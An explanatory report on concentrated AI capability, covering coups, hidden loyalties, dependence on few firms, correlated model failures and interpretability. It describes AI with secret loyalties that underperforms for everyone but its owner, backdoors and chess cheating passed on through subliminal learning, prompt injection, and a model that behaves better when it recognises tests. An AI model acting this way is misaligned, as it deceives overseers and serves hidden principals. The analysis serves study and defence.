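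The belief that AI competition has a finish line may be wrong. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that there is none, and that knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The short lag of Chinese models supports the point about leaks. A lead might last longer if AI research becomes largely automated, but the evidence for that is still mixed. Officials who expect a finish line will race towards it whether or not it exists, so persuading them that there isn't one could reduce the danger as much as removing a competitor would.

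Unlike firms, states also have no government above them. American law could hold every American developer to the same speed limit, but no court could impose one on both the United States and China. In his essay, as quoted by NPR, Amodei asks that any agreement with China have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be "militarily existential". Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. If so, a long delay in discovering a secret project could make an agreement fail even when both governments would prefer to keep it.

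Concentration might make a treaty easier to verify, because inspectors can watch a few very large developers in each country more easily than hundreds of small ones. Without the treaty, concentration would do little for safety, since two governments that can't check on each other have the same reason to hurry whether each has one developer or ten.

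## How exclusive capability could become political and economic control

A company or government that won the AI race would have AI that nobody else had. That alone wouldn't give it political or economic control, because courts, voters, soldiers, customers and rivals could still constrain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why these checks would fail. A small group might bypass them suddenly. Firms might weaken them over years as everyone comes to depend on their models. Or a government might take control of the developers and use their models against its own citizens or other countries.

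### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Rulers need people to drive the tanks, collect the taxes and guard the prisoners, and a dictator falls if enough of them refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do this work instead, allowing a handful of people, or even one, to take over a country and keep control of it. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, where coups are rare today because soldiers stay loyal to its institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

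"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" considers AI well beyond the systems of 2025, able to outperform top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and to run robots that replace soldiers. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

AI workers could end up loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. Their developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. Years later, the head of state orders them to surround the parliament. The robots might obey even if human soldiers would have refused.

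A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while it secretly works for someone else. Inserting one into a leading model in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI did most of a company's programming, however, its chief executive could order the AI to insert the loyalty, and no human engineer would need to know. That model would then help build the next one and pass the loyalty on, until a later model was running military equipment. The loyalty could therefore be inserted long before any military considered buying the product. Outside testers might also miss it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that detection was low overall for the first test models deliberately built with hidden loyalties.

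Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the best AI for hacking, weapons research or political strategy. An executive with much better research AI than anyone else could also make other AI models secretly loyal to them, in ways that outsiders lack the skill to detect. A secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities without anyone else realising.

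Forethought describes several routes from these risk factors to a seizure of power:

| Route | What it requires | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to stage a coup | Autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above the law | Several officials must approve large operations, and weapons refuse illegal orders |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Autonomous weapons and a compromised developer | Audits, and several independent suppliers |
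| Someone hacks the weapons | Autonomous weapons with shared flaws, and far better hacking AI than the defenders have | Defenders get the best hacking AI first |
| Someone secretly builds a private force | Automated research and factories | Officials oversee weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons |
| A leader uses AI advice to stage an ordinary coup or dismantle checks legally | Much better AI for strategy, propaganda and law than opponents have | Many people get strategic AI, and governments may not use AI for party purposes |

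The first three routes require an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, though it need not rely on them for everything. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

### Few projects, and few people inside them

Capability can become more concentrated between projects, when fewer organisations can build the best models, or within a project, when fewer of its people can use them. Most measures of concentration capture only the first kind. Ten equally capable companies with equal market shares would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of just 1,000 out of a possible 10,000. But if only three people in each company could use its best model without restrictions, only thirty people in the world would have unrestricted access to models that capable.

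In 2025 many employees of the leading developers could use new models with few safeguards, months before the public got a restricted version. Forethought expects fewer employees to have this access in future, because companies will have good reasons to restrict a model that can design weapons, and because fewer employees will need it once AI does the research. Chief executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions, and a head of state could demand access on grounds of national security. Restrictions meant to protect the public could therefore also shut out the employees most likely to notice if leaders misused the model.

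Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties but not with everyone, because the risk of a coup is greatest when only one party has them, while public release creates the greatest risk of terrorism. A hacking model might go first to people who defend critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use it. Strategic advice is less dangerous to share widely, so most people should have access to it, or at least all the main political parties, the AI company's auditors and members of the legislature.

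An army that buys from several suppliers to guard against a coup also needs their AI to come from independent projects. If four manufacturers all design their drones with the same developer's AI, one hidden loyalty could still reach every drone. Even with independent AI, a quarter of the army's drones might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The rest would have to be programmed and equipped to resist, so someone has to decide in advance when one military system may fight another.

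Forethought also wants developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. It admits that such rules can be vague when they matter. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the president and the courts may each claim to be acting lawfully, and a model would have to choose between them.

A leader who wants power might also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. That seems right for an ambitious executive who has never seriously considered a coup, but it's less reassuring about a president who has already replaced the officials who enforce the contract.

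### Growing dependence on a few firms

A few companies could gain control gradually, without military force and perhaps without breaking any laws. As businesses organise their work around these companies' models, profits and bargaining power concentrate in the companies, and governments find it increasingly hard to oppose them.

Businesses are already fairly dependent on a few developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the use of language models through companies' own software. That implies an HHI of at least about 2,580, more than twice the figure for OpenRouter. The two figures cover different years and kinds of customer, but they support the suspicion that big companies switch models less readily than OpenRouter's users do.

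An episode from 2026 shows how much influence a few people in the industry can have. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May giving the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him and argued that this would slow American companies against China, and he cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. This was ordinary lobbying, and nobody appears to have threatened to withdraw a service, which is what the companies do in Özcan and colleagues' Silicon Blackmail scenario. But dependence on AI could make such calls more persuasive, because a president who believes the country's security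 rests on three companies will be reluctant to slow any of them.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes large AI firms as both too big and too strategically important to fail. A bank that is too big to fail can take risks knowing that taxpayers will rescue it, and an AI developer might reason the same way. Companies can also try to influence voters. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions one documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

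Ordinary people could also lose bargaining power. Strikes give workers leverage because employers need them, and governments need a prosperous population to pay taxes. Forethought compares the danger to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue become less accountable to their citizens. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to care whether anyone else prospered. Elections would continue, but voters would have less leverage between elections. This effect depends on AI replacing a large share of workers. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, their bargaining power could grow.

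### Countries without a frontier developer

Suppose a firm in a country with no frontier developer employs people for $100 million a year, and a foreign company's AI can do the same work for $40 million. If the firm switches to the AI, it saves $60 million, the developer's country gets $40 million, and the firm's former employees lose $100 million in wages. The firm's country comes out ahead only if those employees find new jobs that pay more than $40 million in total. If the developer had no competitors, it could charge $95 million, and the new jobs would then have to pay more than $95 million.

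Competition therefore matters a great deal to countries that only buy AI. An open-weight model that can do the same job for $20 million limits what the foreign developer can charge, even if few firms switch to it. If open-weight models fell several years behind, or their developers stopped publishing them, these countries would lose that protection.

A country can't avoid the problem by refusing to use AI, since its firms would be competing with firms that use it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use was spreading unusually fast but was still concentrated in a few regions. In the United States, 40% of employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. Countries that adopt AI late would send less money abroad, but they would also miss productivity gains.

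For countries that rely on foreign AI models, the loss of choice may matter more than the loss of income. When the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers abroad could not vote on the decision or appeal it in their own courts. Access returned within three weeks, and a hospital system or tax office that relied on such a model could probably cope with an interruption that short. But its government would remember the cutoff the next time Washington asked for something.

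Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes several attempts to avoid depending on foreign AI developers. India gives its own developers public money and computing power, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The European Union is funding large computing centres, and the Gulf states are investing their sovereign wealth. These projects could give a country a fallback for everyday public services, but most still rely on imported chips, and a domestic model a year or two behind the frontier wouldn't replace the best one in fields such as cybersecurity.

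### When a government directs the developers

A state can control a company without seizing it. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, government contracts, export controls, shareholdings and national security vetoes, and that by this definition the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

The American government used or threatened several of these in 2026:

- In late February the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, under which businesses must accept government contracts for goods the president calls critical. Fortune, in an article quoted on SoylentNews, described this as a possible "soft nationalization".
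- The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that can cost a company its defence business.
- In June Trump signed a directive on getting the most advanced AI to American soldiers and intelligence agencies. The same day, according to Buntz, he said his team would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies.
- OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, Kalash writes.

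Owning shares in a developer differs from controlling it. A 5% non-voting stake would give the government some of the profits but almost no say, while the export-control letter in June took two models off the market even though the government owned no part of Anthropic. A planner should judge how far nationalisation has gone by who can order a developer to release, withhold or alter a model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the end of February that it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as a government project, though he didn't think this likely on the current path, as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. An elected government is at least answerable to voters. But under a single national project, the armed forces would depend on one supplier, with no equally capable rival to audit its models, which is one reason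 Forethought is wary of such a project. A government takeover could stop a company's chief executive from staging a coup but make it easier for a president to stage one. Its overall effect on the risk of a coup would depend on whether the legislature and the courts could see what the project was doing and stop it.

Control may also expand once it starts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a government trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions. Competitors and open-weight models catch up within months, so the government would soon need to license developers and limit what researchers may publish. These restrictions would give it power over ordinary research and business even if it had no intention of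 staging a coup. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to attack.

### What a decisive national lead would have to deliver

A government that controlled the best AI might also use it against other countries. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China, so only the other country's strength could limit what the leading country does.

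To dominate another great power, the country with the best model would need to turn it into weapons, defences or economic output before its rival caught up. This would take enough factories, materials and energy to produce the new equipment in quantity. The leading country would also have to prevent retaliation, because a rival with a few nuclear submarines it couldn't find could still destroy its cities. A rival that expected to lose everything might also sabotage the leader's data centres while the project was still under way.

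The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, a war would have been terrible, and many Americans would have opposed one. Turning a decisive lead into control therefore also requires leaders willing to use it and people or machines that will carry out their orders. AI that replaced soldiers could make it easier to get those orders carried out.

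The case for a decisive lead rests mostly on speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, an eight-month lead would be worth nearly seven years of ordinary progress. An air force with equipment seven years ahead of its rival's would have a large advantage, but not always a decisive one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Weapons probably fall in between, because their software could improve quickly but building and testing the hardware would still take time.

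A country could also become dominant through economic growth, without a surprise attack. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about 4.6 times as large after ten years. It could then outspend its rival on almost everything. This would require the rival to stay behind for a decade, but Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier.

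### Does invention matter as much as adoption?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing the best AI would decide which country becomes most powerful. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on how widely a country can spread a new technology through its economy. His book draws on the history of Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. In the 1980s, for example, Japan excelled at making memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead. On this view, a country with many competent engineers and a slightly worse model could overtake the country that invented the best one.

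Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that new technologies take time to have much effect. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and cautious managers slow adoption further. Capability is therefore a poor measure of power, which the paper defines as the ability to change one's environment.

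Supporters of the decisive-lead theory reply that AI might do the adapting itself, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. The disagreement is over whether advanced AI still needs people to change how they work before it can have large effects, and Sarma and colleagues call it the "diffusion crux". A sufficiently capable system might learn an organisation's habits on the job and solve its own deployment problems, but regulation, liability and public opposition could delay even a system like that. They find the evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which shows that people will try a new tool quickly, but not that a ministry will reorganise itself around one.

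People plotting a coup don't need the whole economy to adopt AI. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption would protect a country well against robot soldiers that obey one man, since an army has to buy them first, and it would give workers and voters time to respond to growing dependence. But it offers little protection against a small group that already has exclusive access to powerful hacking or propaganda tools.

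Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI. It treats concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommends decentralisation partly for that reason. They therefore agree with Forethought on many policies, though they disagree about how capable AI will become and how quickly institutions will hand work over to it.

### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

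If several developers have equally good models, each can look for hidden loyalties in the others' products and defend customers against the others' attacks. The same is true of countries with similar capability. Leads have been brief in recent years, so this is a serious objection to any scenario in which one company or state gets ahead of all the others.

Forethought accepts much of this objection and considers the danger significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier. It still sees a serious risk when there are several, because rivals can't counter capabilities they don't know about. A company might secretly use a new model for months, which could matter a great deal in a period of very fast progress. The objection therefore depends partly on leads staying short, including leads in unreleased models.

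The protection that rival developers offer also depends on their independence from one another. If there are three American companies, two of them can restrain an ambitious chief executive at the third, but all three offer much less protection against a president who can give them orders. Chinese developers would do little to protect American citizens from that president, although they might stop him or her from dominating other countries. For each threat, a planner would need to know which rivals could detect it in advance and which would be free to act.

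### How experts rate the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

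One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", in which 80 experts claimed expertise. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, experts rated its severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average, the fourth highest and just below the top three at 3.49, and put the probability of a catastrophe at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate of that probability fell to 11%. For competition between developers, it fell from about 17% to 7%, so the experts seem to think that competition is easier to deal with than the concentration of power. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

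All respondents, whatever their specialism, also received a separate question about which three risks worried them most. Power centralisation was among the choices of 23.5%, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

The 18% is for a category that covers inequality as well as political control, so it isn't the probability of a coup. Outcomes that counted as catastrophic included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule. An expert who feared large economic losses but thought coups impossible could have given the same answer as one who feared mainly coups. On the study's scale for democratic harm, an authoritarian takeover that stopped short of global democratic collapse counted as severe, one level below catastrophic.

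The number is probably also somewhat high, because people who specialise in a risk tend to worry about it. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The panel may also have missed relevant events and perspectives. It finished before the American government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026, which might have changed some answers about state control. Only five of the roughly 210 experts whose region the study records came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where most countries would buy their AI from others.

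## Shared failures when many users depend on few models

Concentrated AI capability can also cause harm when nobody is trying to gain power. A bank, a hospital and a tax office may each compare the available models, sensibly pick the best one, and end up with the same one. If that model fails, all three fail at the same time. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an organisation can't see this danger from its own position, because it depends on what everyone else has bought.

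### A hundred organisations and one supplier

Suppose a hundred organisations each face a 1% chance of failure on a given day. On average one of them fails per day, whether they use a hundred separate suppliers or all share one. But the failures fall very differently:

| | Separate, independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody fails | 37% | 99% |
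| Chance that more than ten fail | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred fail | Effectively zero | 1% |

Each organisation faces the same 1% risk in both columns, so none has a reason of its own to pay more for an unpopular supplier. Society does, because customers can use another bank's card when one bank's payment system fails, but not when every bank's system fails at once.

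The cause of a shared failure affects how soon anyone notices it and how much a backup helps:

| Shared cause | What users see | Value of a second model from another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service stops | High, if it runs on other equipment and has spare capacity |
| Common error or bias | Answers arrive on time, but some are wrong | Low, if both models make the same mistakes |
| Weakness that attackers can reuse | Often nothing until the attack | Moderate, if the same trick doesn't work on both |

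Attackers may raise the chance of failure above 1%, because a popular model attracts attacks that an obscure one would not. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI system that reads them obeys. Suppose a reliable trick costs $1 million to develop and each break-in earns $50,000. Developing it to attack one organisation would lose money, but if a hundred organisations use the same model, the trick could earn $5 million.

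### Outages, and backups that fail too

On 23 July 2026 some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's service for developers had trouble for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system removed network routes by mistake. The provider's automatic defences against attack then dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was also the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Two very different models can therefore fail together if they run on the same equipment.

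On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within about an hour and a half of one another. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Grok failed after an outage at SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic had rented computing capacity from SpaceX since May. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not name the partners. It is plausible that Claude failed because it relied on the same data centre, but nobody has confirmed this.

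OpenAI blamed its own routing error, which began more than an hour after Claude's problems. The three outages could have coincided by chance, but that would be rare. Even if each company had a serious outage on one day in twenty, three independent outages would fall on the same day only about once in 22 years. Some users suspected that when Claude and Grok failed, people had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it.

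There is no proof of this, but such a chain reaction could easily happen. Suppose three services each handle 100 requests a second and have capacity for 130. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each of those receives 150 requests a second and fails too. A backup supplier needs enough spare capacity for all the customers who have chosen it, and no customer can check that on its own.

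Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, had problems the same morning. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor blamed them on trouble at Grok and Claude.

Even a small shared cause of failure can greatly reduce the value of a second supplier. If two suppliers each fail independently on 1% of days, both fail on the same day about once every 27 years. If a tenth of each supplier's failures come from something they share, such as a data centre, both fail on the same day about once every two and a half years. Shared causes are hard to avoid because most developers depend on the same few chipmakers and data centre owners. A second supplier still helps when a failure starts inside one company, as when OpenAI took ChatGPT's website down for about 40 minutes by sending too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

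### Wrong answers in common

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

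Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This result suggests that competition at the frontier may reduce variety among models.

Part of the agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and would also tempt people answering independently. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer, and the test will count this as a shared error.

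Newer studies mostly point the same way, but the size of the effect depends on the task:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, errors by frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07.
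- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.90 among one group of models over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Those two also performed best, so in this case the better models had the more independent errors.

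These correlations determine how much an organisation gains by consulting several models. If n models are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = (variance for one model) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Three independent models would cut the variance by 67%. At a correlation of 0.77, three models would cut it by only 15%, and even an unlimited number by only 23%.

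A vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to show whether all the models get the same question wrong. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair has one mistake in common, so the correlation is the same for every pair. If the models get questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 wrong, all three fail on question 1. If they get 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 wrong, at least one model is right on every question, though the correlations are unchanged.

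*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so an organisation using every model would still have had no correct answer to them. That is a joint failure rate of 5.2%, compared with 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

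Shared errors can greatly affect the people that models judge. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If twenty employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all twenty used one model for the same job, they would interview the same people and 75% would get none. When the employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but employers using these models could also repeatedly reject a good applicant because of the same mistake.

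### Traits that spread through training data

Models can come to share traits when developers train one on another's output, even if the output seems unrelated to those traits. This is called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated and extended the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or politician and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences, trained a "student" copy of the same model on them, and asked the student for its favourite animal or politician.

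One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. For one of the animal preferences, a statistical test could barely distinguish the two kinds of number sequence, so a developer inspecting the data would probably have found nothing. The effect varied, however, and Ministral, one of the three models tested, showed almost none.

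More worrying traits can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could not win honestly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. An attacker who learned a backdoor's trigger could use it against every product that had inherited the backdoor.

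Subliminal learning usually works only when the teacher and student come from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt into more specialised ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated base models. The number of base models in use therefore matters more than the number of products. If a hundred companies divide equally between two base models, about half of all pairs of companies share one, compared with 4% if they divide equally among twenty.

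The channel may also be unreliable outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they retrained all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it generally weakened when the student's standing instructions changed. Dubiński and colleagues got their backdoor and chess results by training students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or symbol as well as its output. A company can do that with its own models or open-weight ones, but usually not with a rival's closed model. The companies most at risk are probably those that cheaply adapt a popular open-weight model using data from another version of it.

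### What financial regulators worry about

Financial regulators have studied these dependencies closely because banks are connected and problems can spread quickly between them. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 53% figure measures how much firms depend on outside suppliers for important systems, but not how many firms depend on the same supplier.

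In November 2026, European Central Bank researchers found that the same AI technology could expose firms to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another might use it to manage investments, and a fault in the model could affect both. A regulator who looked only for banks using AI for the same task would miss this shared risk.

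Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned that firms may depend on a few model and cloud providers and also use overlapping data (Panda, 2026, *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks*). South African regulators have asked whether some AI suppliers should count as systemically important, as some banks do. They also asked whether AI agents at different firms might all buy or sell at once and make markets more volatile (HeadTopics, *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*).

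As a cautionary example, the South African paper cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted banks in several countries in July 2024. The incident is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can spread through finance, but it wasn't an AI failure, so it is little help in estimating how often AI models will cause such mistakes.

American regulators are already asking banks how they would shut down AI agents, and European regulators want better recovery plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Britain's Treasury can place a supplier under direct supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system, and Shelby writes that commentators expect it to do this to large AI and cloud companies.

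Shelby thinks existing rules could still miss the most typical AI failure. British firms have to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, usually expressed as a length of time. But a model that scores loan applications can keep returning scores promptly while they become less accurate, perhaps because its supplier has changed it. The service never stops, so nobody records a breach. If many lenders use that model, they could all misjudge the same borrowers for months.

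### When one good model is better than variety

Widely used models also have advantages. More people test them and report problems, and the developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, whereas everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model must install the fix. In August 2025, three infrastructure bugs began to make some of Claude's answers worse without causing an outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users started reporting problems early that month and that the company had fixed the bugs by mid-September. Finding the faults took weeks, but customers didn't have to repair anything.

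Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Having every employer use the same randomly chosen model gave the worst results of any arrangement with language models.

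A rough rule can show when sharing one model is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the shared model fails and t the time it takes to repair, and let q and u be the same quantities for each of the varied models. Let m be how many times worse it is for everyone to fail together than for the same failures to happen separately. Sharing does less harm if

p × t × m < q × u

If a shared model fails half as often as separate models would and its developer repairs it four times as fast, each user has one-eighth of the downtime. Sharing is then better as long as an hour of downtime does less than eight times as much harm when it hits everyone at once. For drafting emails or summarising meetings, simultaneous outages are probably about as harmful as separate ones, so everyone might as well use the best model. For payments or ambulance dispatch, they could be far more than eight times as harmful,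 because people have no alternative.

Scrutiny helps most with faults that people can recognise. If every lender's model gives the same wrong credit score, no lender gets a different answer that might prompt someone to investigate. It may be worth checking a sample of such decisions with a quite different system, or with people, even if the check is less accurate on average.

An organisation can also use the best model and keep a fallback that doesn't rely on AI. A call centre with enough staff to take over from a chatbot can keep running when a data centre fails. Shelby warns that such fallbacks often exist only on paper, because firms cut the staff or scrap the old software once the AI works well. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, two companies make the leading models and almost everyone uses AI. A planner testing a policy against that scenario should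 check whether anyone in it could still do the work without AI.

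## What can be known about a model's inner workings, and by whom

All users of a popular model would share its hidden faults, so somebody has to find them. Ordinary testing may miss them if the model behaves well in every situation the testers thought of. Researchers can also examine a model's internals or read what it writes while it works. Both methods give useful but unreliable evidence, and few people outside the developer can do either properly for the best closed models.

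### Concepts and computations inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that studying a handful of a mouse's neurons can take five years, while a computer can collect billions of signals from a model in minutes. The hard part is making sense of them. Bau reduces the problem to working out what information the activations contain and which of it the model uses.

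A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding information. Researchers record the activations while a model reads texts about cats, then while it reads texts about other things, and subtract one average from the other:

d = average(cats) − average(other texts)

The probe scores a new text with activations a by computing a · d, which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in d and adding the results. If there were only three activations, with an average of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for cat texts and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for other texts, the difference d would be (0.8, 0, 0.4). A text with activations (1, 0.5, 0.5) would score 1.0 and probably be about cats, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would score 0.16 and probably not be.

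A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model that evaluates loan applications might represent an applicant's sex simply because first names reveal it. To find out whether this affects the decision, researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting the direction d while it runs, then see whether the decision changes.

Steering exposed a serious problem with Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests at first showed no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The true rate could be higher because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, though altering activations can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

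Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, produces its own list. It approximates each set of activations as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

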